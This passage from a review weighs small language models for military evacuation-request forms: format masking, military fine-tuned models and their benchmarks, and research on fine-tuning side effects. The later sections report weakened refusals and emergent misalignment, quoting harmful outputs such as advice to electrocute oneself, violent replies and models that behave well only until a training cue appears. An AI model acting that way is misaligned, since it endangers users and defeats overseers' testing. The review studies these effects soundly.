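These averages combine very different cases. On two of the five kinds of problem, the models scored almost zero in both modes. On the sums, they found the right answer 32.2 percent of the time without the mask, but only 3.3 percent of outputs were both correct and usable. The mask raised that to 5.3 percent. The 1.7-billion-weight model, SmolLM2, became more accurate under the mask because it wrote JSON so poorly without it. The key-tracking results are harder to explain, because prompting alone produced valid output 98.7 percent of the time, yet the mask cut correct answers from 29.0 to 16.5 percent. Ray also tested a model with 3 billion weights, and its correct answers fell from 39.0 to 23.7 percent.

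A separate calendar test isolates the problem better. A 1.5-billion-weight model received 200 requests, each giving a date, time, length, person and topic, and had to put these into a fixed JSON object. Every output was valid, both when the prompt alone asked for JSON and when the mask was used. With the prompt alone, 183 of the 200 objects were correct (91.5 percent), but with the mask only 96 were (48.0 percent). Of the 104 masked failures, 102 had only the duration wrong, and the other two had both the duration and the topic wrong. In one case a 30-minute meeting with Leo became a 180-minute meeting, which a calendar program would have accepted. The mask did eliminate errors in the topic alone, which occurred in seven of the prompted outputs.

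### The same prompt with and without a mask

The October 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues covered eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. Ten solved problems, and the largest only extracted answers from text that other models had written. The researchers ran each comparison with and without the mask, keeping the prompt and the expected format the same. Masks that enforced both the format and simple rules about the answer never lowered average accuracy in the main comparisons.

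Some of the gains from masking reflect strict scoring. Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, scored 86.7 percent on school maths when it wrote JSON with a mask. Without one it scored zero, because only 0.2 percent of its outputs counted as readable. A less strict program might have recovered many of the unreadable answers. The 17.4-point gain on the last-letter task, however, came from the four-letter rule. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights scored 53.6 percent both with no mask and with a mask that enforced only the format, and 71.0 percent once the mask included the rule.

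A small side experiment in the same study comes closest to a military classification task. The researchers prompted four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative". A mask that allowed only those two words left three models' accuracy unchanged and raised the fourth's by 0.2 points. The researchers then kept the prompt but changed the mask to allow only other words, such as "Good" or "Disappointing", and accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. The loss came from the conflict between the prompt and the mask, not from any change in the models' ability to interpret the reviews.

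### Whether both results can be right

The proof also limits how much harm a mask can do by itself. Suppose an unmasked model produces a valid output with probability $v$. Masking never lowers the probability of any valid output, so the correct answer loses nothing, and the only probability left to redistribute is the $1-v$ that used to go to invalid outputs. Therefore

$$P_{\text{masked}}(\text{wrong}) \le P(\text{valid but wrong}) + (1 - v)$$

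In the calendar test, all 200 unmasked outputs were valid. Even allowing for chance, the unmasked validity rate $v$ was very likely above 98.5 percent, so the mask alone could have raised the share of wrong objects by at most about 1.5 points. Ray measured an increase of 43.5 points. On the key-tracking problems, the limit was 1.3 points and the measured loss was 12.5. The mask must therefore have blocked outputs that Ray's validity check accepted, or the two modes must have differed in some other way, of which several are possible.

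The masked and unmasked runs may have used different prompts. The calendar prompt that Ray prints names the tool but none of its six arguments, and the schema rejects any object that uses other argument names. A small model is unlikely to guess "duration_minutes" correctly 200 times in a row, so the unmasked runs probably used a fuller prompt than the printed one. If the masked runs used a shorter prompt, the comparison did not isolate the effect of the mask.

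Field order is another possible cause. A validity check accepts JSON fields in any order, but masking software often imposes the schema's order. Ray's requests give the duration first, while the schema puts it after the date and start time. Writing the duration straight after several other numbers may make the model more likely to copy it wrongly. Some masking programs also forbid the space that usually follows a colon in JSON, which could cause mistakes because the model would rarely have seen numbers written that way in training.

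The serving software may also be at fault. Ray tested the simple answer schema on two programs for serving models. The results for the two Qwen models, which are from the same family as the calendar model, held up on both programs, but SmolLM2's accuracy changed. One of the programs also needed a patch before the tests would run. Ray did not repeat the calendar test on the second program. A mask that only failed to end the number after "30" cannot explain the error with Leo's meeting, because "180" is wrong from its first digit.

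Neither paper identifies the cause. Ray traces the errors to the duration field but does not explain them, and Nguyen and colleagues did not rerun Ray's tasks. A simple test could narrow down the cause by feeding the 183 correct unmasked outputs through the mask, token by token, and recording the first token it blocks. If it blocks none, that would rule out the mask and leave the prompt, the software or the sampling settings, which Ray does not report.

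Both results can be right, because Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of a mask with everything else held constant, while Ray measured what a small model did when a team switched on its schema feature. Ray's test is closer to the situation of a unit installing such a system. Its result is a reason to run the finished system with and without the schema and compare the contents of the forms, since the pass rate on the format check was 100 percent in both cases.

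### How much the prompt costs and how much the mask costs

Two other 2026 studies tried to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it, and they reached opposite conclusions. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion weights on maths, science questions and logic puzzles. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it with the mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Asking for a format made the answers worse even when the models ignored it.

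Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, found nearly the reverse on 500 competition maths problems. Their study received funding from Lockheed Martin, an arms manufacturer that employs two of them. Describing the schema in the prompt lowered the six models' scores by 0.2 to 5.2 points, and masking lowered them by a further 9 to 28 points. But these figures count correct answers produced without the mask even if they break the required format. When Reddy and colleagues counted only outputs that were both correct and in the right format, prompting alone and masking differed by at most 3.4 points on the same problems, and the largest model scored 47.0 percent with prompting and 47.6 percent with the mask. Masking did lower the same model's score by five points on school maths and seven on problems that required a formula as the answer.

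This matches the overall pattern in Ray's results. Small models can solve fewer problems when they have to answer in a fixed format, and the mask exposes this gap because it stops them from ignoring the format. The two studies also used different models and schemas. Reddy and colleagues required a list of steps, while Lee and colleagues required a single block of reasoning. Nobody has tested how much of the remaining disagreement these differences explain.

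Lee and colleagues found that two newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, did slightly better with enforced JSON than in prose. GPT-5.4 nano also handled JSON well, but its maths score fell by 59 points when the software enforced XML, another data format. It often put a promise to solve the problem where the answer should have been. The older GPT-5 nano had scored 86.7 percent with the same prompt and mask. A unit that upgrades its model can therefore lose accuracy in a format that worked before, even though every output still passes the format check.

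### Reasoning first, formatting last

If the form interferes with the reasoning, the two can be separated. The model first writes its working in free text, then reads that draft and fills in the form, with the mask active only in the second step. Once the draft contains the answer, the model assigns much higher probability to the form's tokens, so the mask has less to remove. The two steps can be separate calls to the model or a single pass in which the mask switches on when the reasoning ends.

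Several experiments found gains:

- Reddy and colleagues compared this method with masking from the first token across six models and four sets of problems. The average share of correct and valid answers rose from 32.9 to 43.5 percent. A model with 1 billion weights went from 15.2 to 39.0 percent on school maths.
- Lee and colleagues made 72 comparisons between one-step and two-step answers. The two-step version was significantly better in 42 and significantly worse in two.
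- Ray tried several formats on four small models. A schema with only an answer field gave 26.8 percent correct, adding a field for reasons gave 36.5, and reasoning before formatting gave 40.7. With 20 problems of each kind per model, these figures are rough.

The benefit of reasoning before writing the JSON depends on the model. On the last-letter task, Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama 3 scored 71.0 percent when it reasoned first and 2.0 percent when it reasoned inside the JSON. Qwen3 with 8 billion weights did slightly better when it reasoned inside the JSON, scoring 79.6 percent against 76.4 percent.

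The second step also introduces errors. In four models that Reddy and colleagues examined, it turned between 16 and 27 percent of correct drafts into wrong final answers and almost never repaired a wrong draft. The largest model they tested got 76.0 percent of the competition problems right in its drafts and 58.6 percent after formatting. When the draft is regular enough, an ordinary program can do the formatting instead of the model. Ray did this with the calendar outputs and kept all 183 correct ones, because the program only rewrote objects that were already valid. Where a model has to do the formatting, a validator can at least compare the numbers and call signs in the form with those in the draft and the original message.

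The draft is free text, so the mask's guarantees do not apply to it. A system that uses this method has to hide the draft from the operator, or the operator will see unconstrained text that the schema is meant to block.

The added time depends on the hardware. Lee and colleagues report that the two-call version uses roughly twice as many tokens. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the single-pass version needs fewer than 15 extra tokens for the form, though the model still has to write out its reasoning. On a data-center processor handling 500 problems at once, Reddy and colleagues measured total times 13 to 46 percent longer than with masking alone. The delay would be more noticeable on a vehicle computer handling one message at a time. At a hypothetical 20 tokens per second, a 200-token draft would add ten seconds, which is small against the hour allowed for an urgent patient. A 2,048-token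 draft would add more than a minute and a half. Shortening the draft loses most of the gain, at least on hard maths. A model with 8 billion weights scored 28.6 percent with no draft, 29.2 percent with drafts capped at 256 tokens, and 35.0 percent at 2,048 tokens.

### From generated problems to military messages

Nearly all of these experiments use problems that have one correct answer and include all the information needed to reach it. This makes scoring easy but excludes much of the difficulty of the message from the bridge, which has gaps and ambiguities. None of the five studies measures whether a model leaves a field blank when the message does not support a value. Their scores also count all errors equally, although a wrong precedence code matters far more than a wrong smoke marking.

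It is hard to tell whether the loss on a military form would be larger or smaller than in these studies. Most lines of the evacuation request involve copying or choosing from a short list, and need little of the long reasoning that suffered most in the maths tests. Tam and colleagues found that classification often improved under forced JSON, and Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects on simple extraction. But the calendar test, which only required copying values stated in the request, produced one of the largest losses in any of these studies.

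The calendar requests also share one template, with only the names, times and topics changing. Ray gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 41 to 55 percent for the masked model's accuracy. That interval applies only to requests that follow the template, not to requests worded differently or spoken over a bad radio link.

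## Benchmark studies of models fine-tuned on military text

Fine-tuning on military text is meant to teach a model what terms like "urgent-surgical" mean, which a mask that blocks forbidden precedence codes can't do. Since 2024 at least five groups have published such models: US Army analysts, a Korean university team working with a defense company, the company EdgeRunner AI, and two French teams. These five report that fine-tuning improved their models' knowledge of military subjects, but the quality of the evidence varies considerably. They also try to preserve the models' general abilities, so the fine-tuned models will still attempt almost any request.

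### Three kinds of further training

Park, In and colleagues (2026) describe the most fully documented case in *SALUTE*. They are a different team from the Park and colleagues who studied masking. Hanwha Systems, a South Korean defense company, employs three of them and provided 96 percent of the funding. The researchers started with Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion weights that can continue text but has not been trained to follow instructions, and trained it in three stages.

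Continued pretraining trains a model further on next-token prediction, using text from the new field. The team collected 8,119 public US military documents and removed duplicates. A language model rated 15,000 sample passages for military usefulness and text cleanliness, and a small model trained on those ratings scored the rest. Dropping the lowest-scoring 15 percent left about 107 million tokens. When the team dropped 30 percent, the trained model did worse on military questions than with no filtering, so the stricter filter probably removed useful material.

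Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of requests and good responses, raising the probability of each response given its request. A larger model, with 30 billion weights, wrote 255,000 such pairs from passages of doctrine and official defense news. For each passage, it wrote questions that the passage could answer, then answered them using that passage and up to three related ones. About 64 percent of the pairs come from news.

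Preference training uses two responses to the same request, one better than the other. The method here, direct preference optimization, compares the model in training, $\pi$, with a frozen copy from the start of the stage, $\pi_0$. If $y^+$ is the better response and $y^-$ the worse one, then

$$\Delta = \log\frac{\pi(y^+)}{\pi_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-)}{\pi_0(y^-)}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

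Training lowers the loss by making the better response more probable than it was and the worse one less probable. The constant $\beta$ was 0.1. At the start, $\Delta$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the better response becomes ten times as probable and the worse one a tenth as probable, $\Delta$ rises to 4.6 and the loss falls to 0.49.

For 19,000 of the military questions, the 30-billion-weight model wrote a fluent but flawed answer to serve as the worse response in a pair. Some of these answers left out a condition, some were too general, and some confused one role or procedure with another. The team mixed these pairs with 273,000 general ones. All the training took about 166 processor-hours on data-center hardware, which is within reach of a fairly small organization.

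### What each stage added

The team tested the model on 973 multiple-choice questions with four options each and 2,638 open questions, all drawn from 1,200 passages kept out of training. Another model scored the answers to the open questions from 0 to 100 against a reference answer. The general average covers public tests of broad knowledge, truthfulness, science, school maths and instruction following.

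| Training | Multiple choice | Open questions | General average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.04 | 56.02 | 63.95 |
| Continued pretraining only | 78.52 | 60.68 | 62.96 |
| Supervised only | 80.26 | 62.12 | 61.14 |
| Continued pretraining, then supervised | 85.09 | 63.49 | 61.72 |
| Supervised, then preference | 84.58 | 63.54 | 64.58 |
| All three | 86.02 | 64.51 | 64.69 |

The full sequence halved the share of wrong multiple-choice answers, from 28 to 14 percent. But a unit that did no training of its own would download the standard Qwen3-8B, which already follows instructions and scored 77.28, rather than the raw starting model, so the practical gain is closer to nine points. The tuned model made about 1.8 times as many errors as GPT-5, which scored 92.18 without special training.

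Continued pretraining added little once the other stages were in place, even though it looks like the stage that teaches doctrine. Leaving it out lowered the score by 1.4 points, or about 14 of 973 questions, which could be chance. The question-answer pairs, which also come from doctrine and news, seem to have supplied most of the knowledge.

On the five general tests that every version took, the average fell slightly, from 63.95 for the starting model to 63.44 for the finished one. The general average in the table appears to fall during supervised training and then recover to slightly above its starting point. The recovery is partly due to the first two rows leaving out the instruction-following test, because the models at that stage can't yet follow instructions.

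Instruction following declined more. Each test prompt sets requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit or a format, and the model passes only if its response meets all of them. The finished model passed 70.97 percent of prompts, compared with 76.34 percent for the standard Qwen3-8B. For a form-filling task, this score matters more than the general average because the task consists mostly of meeting stated requirements.

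The model was weakest on the kind of doctrine that bounded tasks depend on. It correctly answered 98 percent of multiple-choice questions about the purpose of exercises and deployments in the news, but only 80 to 81 percent of those about the steps of a procedure or when a rule applies.

### Forgetting and replay data

Training a model on new material can damage its old abilities, because both depend on the same weights. Researchers call this forgetting, and the usual remedy is replay, or mixing general examples into the new training data. Park and colleagues used 939,000 general examples alongside the 255,000 military pairs in the longer of two supervised phases, so nearly four in five examples were general.

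Without the general examples, the general average after supervised training was 56.00 instead of 61.72, and military multiple-choice accuracy was 81.60 instead of 85.09. The version without these examples also had fewer training steps, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate their effect, but it provides no evidence that concentrating on military material produces a better military model.

A model can also lose some of its new military knowledge in later training. When the team ran preference training on general pairs alone, military multiple-choice accuracy fell from 85.09 to 84.06. Adding the 19,000 military pairs raised it to 86.02 and left the general average almost unchanged. Developers who fine-tune a model on doctrine and later give it general training would therefore need to test it on doctrine again.

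### TRACLM: three generations on three different models

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes TRACLM, a family of models built at an analysis center within US Army Futures Command. Analysts there had used an open model to summarize documents from a large Army experiment and found that it handled jargon and descriptions of equipment poorly. They collected more than 4,300 unclassified Army publications, about 80 million tokens, and trained three successive models.

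| Version | Starting model | Training | Army exam questions | MilBench average | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | RedPajama, 3 billion weights | Army publications as plain text | 31.47 | 36.11 | 24.24 |
| v2 | Llama 2, 7 billion | The same kind of text, then 52,000 general question-answer pairs | 57.69 | 52.19 | 44.62 |
| v3 | Mistral, 7 billion | 500,000 Army and 300,000 general question-answer pairs | 69.93 | 69.20 | 61.33 |

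MilBench is the center's own test suite. Its exam has 577 multiple-choice questions from West Point courses and staff-college study guides. The average score combines the exam with four other Army tasks and two general tests.

Each version started from a different and stronger model than the last, though Ruiz and Sell attribute the rising scores to better training data and methods. Training on Army publications can't explain why the general knowledge score rose from 24, about what guessing would give on four-option questions, to 61.

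A fairer comparison is with the developer's instruction-following version of the same Mistral model. TRACLM-v3 beat it by 9.1 points on the Army exam questions and 9.3 points on general knowledge. Army text should have helped much more with the Army questions, so the similar gains suggest that some of the improvement came from the general pairs, or from v3 being better at answering multiple-choice questions in the required format. MilBench scores the most probable valid answer letter among the model's five most probable next tokens, so a model that tends to open with a phrase can lose points.

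Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters and no Army-specific training, scored 72.90 on the exam questions, three points above TRACLM-v3. The gap is 17 questions and may be due to chance, but the newer general-purpose model had at least caught up on the test closest to what an officer has to know. TRACLM-v3 kept a clear lead on the overall average, and more than half of that lead came from one task, deciding whether one sentence follows another in Army text.

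### EdgeRunner's claim of parity with GPT-5

FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim, reporting in *EdgeRunner 20B* that their small fine-tuned model matches or exceeds GPT-5 in ten of twelve comparisons. They work for EdgeRunner AI, whose software runs language models on a user's own computer without a network. The model is a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, fine-tuned on 1.6 million question-answer records generated from military documents and websites. They compared it with the August 2025 version of GPT-5 on four test sets, at three settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a question before it answers.

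| Test set | Questions | Errors against GPT-5, both at medium effort | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | 27% fewer | Tie | Tie | Win |
| Combat medicine | 446 | 32% more | Tie | Tie | Loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | 39% more | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | 5% fewer | Loss | Win | Win |

A "tie" means that a statistical test found no significant difference, not that the two models are equally good, because a small test can miss large differences. On combat medicine at medium effort, the tuned model made 32 percent more errors than GPT-5, and the result still counts as a tie. Calculating back from the published p-value gives a plausible range for the true difference, from 4 percent fewer errors to 68 percent more. For cyber operations, the range is from about half as many errors to more than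 twice as many.

At high effort, the gap was large enough to detect on combat medicine, where the tuned model made about 69 percent more errors than GPT-5. This test set is the closest to the evacuation request.

To show parity, a developer would have to name a margin in advance, such as at most 10 percent more errors, and then show that the whole range of plausible differences falls within it. Only the 5,000-question set is large enough for that. On that set, the two models differed by about 5 percent, with the direction depending on the effort setting, so parity is a fair description. The twelve comparisons produced three wins, two losses and seven ties, and all seven ties came from sets of 142 to 446 questions.

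FitzGerald and colleagues also don't report how the untuned gpt-oss-20b performed on the four military sets, so readers can't tell how much of the tuned model's performance came from the 1.6 million records.

The two models were compared on general ability using six public tests at three effort settings. The tuned model tied in seventeen of the eighteen comparisons and lost one, school maths at low effort. One significant result among eighteen comparisons is about what chance would produce. But small tests can hide losses. On grade-school science at medium effort, the tuned model made 28 percent more errors, yet the difference was not statistically significant.

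The result depended on careful settings. After more than 40 training runs, FitzGerald and colleagues settled on a very low learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. In one run with ten times that rate and a smaller batch of examples per step, the model made about six times as many errors on combat arms as the final version and more than twice as many on general military knowledge. They also compared settings on the same four test sets they used to report results, which tends to inflate the chosen model's scores.

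### Two French projects

racineai's *Mistral-Military-24B* is a French-first model with 24 billion weights. Its developer ran continued pretraining on about 4 billion tokens of open military text in 30 languages, nearly forty times as much as SALUTE used. The developer then merged the result with the ordinary instruction-following version of the same Mistral model, combining the weight changes of both, to keep its conversational ability.

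The fine-tuned model scored 57.6 percent on its developer's own 561-question test, compared with 50.9 percent for the Mistral model it builds on, a difference of about 38 questions. One of those questions asked for the name of France's new nuclear attack submarine, the Suffren, and the untuned model had named a ballistic-missile submarine. Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model with no military fine-tuning, scored 72.4 percent.

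The other project was an entry in a 2025 French competition on adapting models to defense. Rousseau, Perroux and colleagues, from the telecoms company Orange and the newspaper Ouest-France, adapted a Mistral model with 7 billion weights using ministry web pages, internal doctrine and regulations, Wikipedia and press articles (*O_FT@EvalLLM2025*, 2025). They report that the adapted model knew more about defense and performed better on defense tasks than the original, with general ability at least comparable.

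### Tests that developers write and grade themselves

All five groups wrote or assembled the military tests on which they judged their own models. Ruiz and Sell keep MilBench private because a model trained on its questions would get a meaningless score. FitzGerald and colleagues keep their tests private, citing national security. They offer audits to US military members and civil servants but publish only error rates relative to GPT-5, so other readers can't see how often either model was wrong.

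The more serious problem is that the same process often produces both the training data and the test. EdgeRunner's staff adapted their training-data pipeline, with different prompts, to produce three of the four test sets. Three Army officers checked those sets, and a search removed near-duplicates of training items. A former Army cyber specialist wrote the fourth and smallest set, on cyber operations, without AI help. SALUTE's test questions also come from the pipeline that produced its training questions. Keeping the source passages for training and testing separate prevents memorized answers, but a model trained on 255,000 questions in one style still has an advantage on test questions in that style.

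Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that, because they split their data by passage and not by document, a test question may come from a manual that the model partly read in training. They also give an example of a faulty generated question that nobody could answer without the original article. It asks what "the message" flown over by General Leclerc's aircraft meant.

Model judges add some uncertainty, though probably less. Park and colleagues had two people with defense experience grade 100 open questions. They scored the standard Qwen3-8B at 55.4 and the tuned model at 62.8, close to the model judge's scores, so the gain was not an artifact of the model judge. The audit of the questions was looser. Five practitioners from a defense company reviewed 400 questions and accepted all of them, but a question could fail one criterion, including factual accuracy, and still pass. *Mistral-Military-24B*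 avoids a model judge by matching answers against the expected text, which is easier to verify but can reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

### More knowledge, same scope

None of this training teaches a model to stay within a task. Every stage raises the probability of good answers, and replay data preserves the model's tendency to answer questions outside the task. Rousseau and colleagues went further by attaching 45 varied sets of opening instructions to their training examples so that the model would perform equally well whatever instructions a user gave it. This is a sensible aim for a general assistant, but it broadens the model's use instead of narrowing it.

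The prompt that generated the military questions in SALUTE required each one to be answerable from its passage, so no question-answer pair has a correct answer saying that the information is missing. Training on these pairs gives a model no examples of leaving a field blank, such as line 8 of an evacuation request, when the passage doesn't supply the information.

Removing the replay data wouldn't confine the model to military tasks either. The drop to 56.00 in the general average means the model gives more wrong answers outside the military field, not that it attempts fewer questions. It will still answer a school maths problem, but its operator will have less reason to trust the answer.

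Some developers set limits on use in the documentation, but these don't change how the models behave. racineai lists target selection and fire control as out of scope, but the published training procedure has no step that would make the model decline such requests. The SALUTE team restricts its model to research and rules out real operations. The model card for TDAC's *traclm-v4-7b-instruct*, the successor to TRACLM, gives the model's purpose as "injecting domain-specific knowledge" and has only "More information needed" under intended uses and limitations.

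Fine-tuning of this kind improves predictability less than one would expect from the scores. An accuracy of 86 percent on exam questions is a poor guide to the error rate on garbled radio messages, which look nothing like exam questions. Fine-tuning also doesn't make the output easier to check, because it is still free text. Given the message from the bridge, the tuned model is more likely to know when code B applies, but it will still answer the question about the tourniquet. None of these benchmarks measures how tuning changes refusals or other conduct.

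A model might also get military knowledge without fine-tuning. The US Army War College reported in 2026 that commercial models without military fine-tuning passed its oral examination, so a large general-purpose model may be enough for an unclassified task with a reliable network. A small model can instead retrieve passages from the relevant manual when it is asked a question. In the SALUTE study, giving the standard Qwen3-8B three retrieved passages per question raised its multiple-choice accuracy from 77.28 to 80.88, still well short of the fine-tuned model's 86.02, and each answer took 3.9 seconds instead of 0.4. The test probably understates the benefit of retrieval, because the team removed the passages behind the test questions from the search index to avoid leaking answers, whereas a real system would include the manual that contains the answer.

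Fine-tuning could narrow a model more directly if the training examples came from one task with a fixed output. None of the five groups did this. Rousseau and colleagues come closest, since their training included set tasks such as summaries and headlines, but the answers were still free text. SALUTE's survey of earlier work lists CMNEE, which has a fixed output structure but is a dataset rather than a tuned general-purpose model. It contains Chinese military news articles labeled for event extraction.

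For the evacuation request, such a study would pair several thousand messages with correct nine-line forms, including messages that omit a field. It would measure the share of forms with all nine lines correct and count blanks separately from invented values. It would also need the untuned model as a baseline, with the same prompt and schema. Without that baseline, the study would have the same gap as EdgeRunner's, and readers could not tell whether the training had helped.

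## Behavioral tests of what else fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning a model on doctrine adjusts the same weights the model uses for every other request, so it can change behavior that military exams don't measure. A change in general behavior caused by training aimed at something else is called disposition drift. For example, a model trained on combat or targeting material might become crueler, less honest or more willing to help with harm in unrelated conversations.

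Fine-tuning can leave a disposition unchanged, weaken it, or alter conduct in an unrelated direction. Each outcome takes a different test to detect.

| Outcome | Invented example from an evacuation-request assistant | Test that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The starting model refused messages describing gunshot wounds, and the tuned model still does | The same legitimate requests, sent to both models |
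| Weakened | The tuned model helps a soldier forge a medical record, which the starting model refused to do | Harmful requests, before and after training |
| Altered in an unrelated direction | A soldier asks the tuned model how to get to sleep, and it suggests something dangerous | Ordinary questions far from the training subject, with a control model trained on harmless material |

### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

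Developers train most public models to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether this training still works after a customer fine-tunes the model for ordinary purposes. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2 with one pass through Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories that the developers' own policies prohibit, such as malware and fraud, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the share of responses that scored 5.

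| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama 2 | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models forgot some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness conflicts with training to avoid harm. Either way, the result matters for replay, because Alpaca is the kind of general data that military developers mix into their training. A developer who replays such data can therefore preserve a model's maths ability and still lose some of its refusals.

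Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse. Mixing in examples of refused requests helped only partly. With 250, 500 and 1,000 such examples added to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses fell from 31.8 percent to 21.8, 19.7 and 22.1 percent, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning. These are 2023 models, and current ones may be more or less affected.

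### Insecure code and broadly harmful answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code that users hadn't asked for. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), when the tuned model was given prompts unrelated to programming, it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash, and advocated human eradication. Betley and colleagues named this effect emergent misalignment.

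The rate depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) gives the original rates as 20 percent on eight questions that the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the fairer estimate because the researchers did not choose those 48 questions for their results.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two controls, one model trained on secure code and another trained on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Neither showed the broad effect. The teaching control also wrote flawed code, so flawed code alone can't be the cause. It differed from the model that showed the effect in that the user had asked for the flaws.

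Researchers have since offered at least four explanations:

- Betley and colleagues point to the intent that the training data implies. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program probably means harm, and the model learns to write as that sort of person would.
- On another account, associated with *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training strengthens a "misaligned persona" already latent in the model, a pattern of internal activity that accompanies many kinds of bad answer.
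- *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow training wears away the earlier safety training.
- *Follow the Gradient* relays an argument that being bad in general is a more stable solution for the training process to reach than being bad only at code, and fits the training data at lower loss.

Domingues and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet test these explanations against one another, because each rests on different models, data and training setups. Some evidence favors the erosion explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that behaved better before fine-tuning degraded more, though they caution that such models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

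### Replications on more models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, which they asked to complete 240 unfinished sentences. A judge model scored each completion from 0 to 10, and they compared every model trained on insecure code with a copy of the same model trained on secure code. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", the secure-code version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship", while the insecure-code version described tracking the person down and killing them with a gun.

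GPT-4o again became misaligned, with worse results on all six tests. Only two of the 12 open models became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one run. Those two have 235 and 671 billion weights, while the published military models described earlier all have 24 billion or fewer. One of the 12 was gpt-oss-20b, the starting point for EdgeRunner 20B, and it scored about one point better after fine-tuning on insecure code than on secure code.

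Schreiber and Goldstein also trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned, regardless of size. They attribute the difference from code to subject matter, since advice that endangers patients is much closer to test questions about harm and safety. Targeting data is closer still, so the reassuring results on code may be a poor guide for military developers.

Domingues and colleagues measured the effect more finely. They put eight open models through 13 training sets known to cause misalignment and scored eight kinds of conduct separately: abuse, hostility to humanity, help with mass-casualty weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, invented facts and flattery. For each model and training set they dropped test items on the same subject as the training, so that a model trained on insecure code got no credit for writing malware. If a model showed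 a behavior at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ after, the shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

The shift measures how much of the distance to 100 percent the rate has covered, so a rise from 10 to 55 percent is a shift of 0.5. Averaged over behaviors and training sets, the shift ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost competence, since the model also dropped nearly seven points on ordinary ability tests. Qwen's shift may be near zero because the training method left much of the model's unusual architecture untouched.

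Domingues and colleagues saw no clear link with model size, and a 14-billion-weight model did worst. Schreiber and Goldstein's consistent cases on code all had more than 200 billion weights, but the largest model in the newer study has 70 billion, so the two findings don't flatly contradict each other. Still, developers can't assume that a small model avoids the problem. Mistral, the company behind Ministral, also made the starting models for several military projects. It is unknown whether those models share Ministral's weakness.

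The controls provide the most useful result for military developers. For 12 of the 13 training sets, Domingues and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on the same prompts with proper answers, and its shift was near zero.

### How solid the finding is, and what reduces it

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that misalignment research, including this strand, needs stronger evidence before anyone bases deployment decisions on it. According to Domingues and colleagues, whose paper shares several authors with *Position*, Gupta and colleagues got substantially different rates when they re-scored identical outputs with different judges and thresholds. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found that rates depend on the threshold. But the direction of change after fine-tuning was the same at every threshold from 50 to 90, across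 three tasks and four models, so a reported change is more trustworthy than a reported rate.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) goes further and calls the effect brittle. Its experiments produced misalignment, which a handful of good examples then seemed to remove almost at once, but the researchers found that this result depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. When they evened out the lengths, the models could swing between good and bad conduct. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* had earlier reported that a small number of correct examples suppresses the problem, and the finding about length is a reason to treat that remedy with some caution.

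Stopping the training early is another remedy. In the code experiments, models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of seven open-model training runs that ended in misalignment, an earlier saved version behaved normally and had at least 90 percent of the final version's skill. No earlier version met both conditions when models were trained on reckless medical advice, because they learned the task and became misaligned at the same time. Customers can't get intermediate versions of GPT-4o, but cutting its learning rate to 3 percent of the default removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of task performance.

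A remedy can also hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied three common ones: diluting bad data with good, fine-tuning on well-behaved examples afterwards, and adding instructions to the training prompts that account for the bad behavior. After each, a model could pass the standard questions but still misbehave when the prompt contained some cue from the training context. The cues were hard to list in advance. A military developer who dilutes doubtful records with general data could end up with a model that behaves well when tested in plain English but badly when given a message in a military format.

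### Refusals in a model tuned on military text

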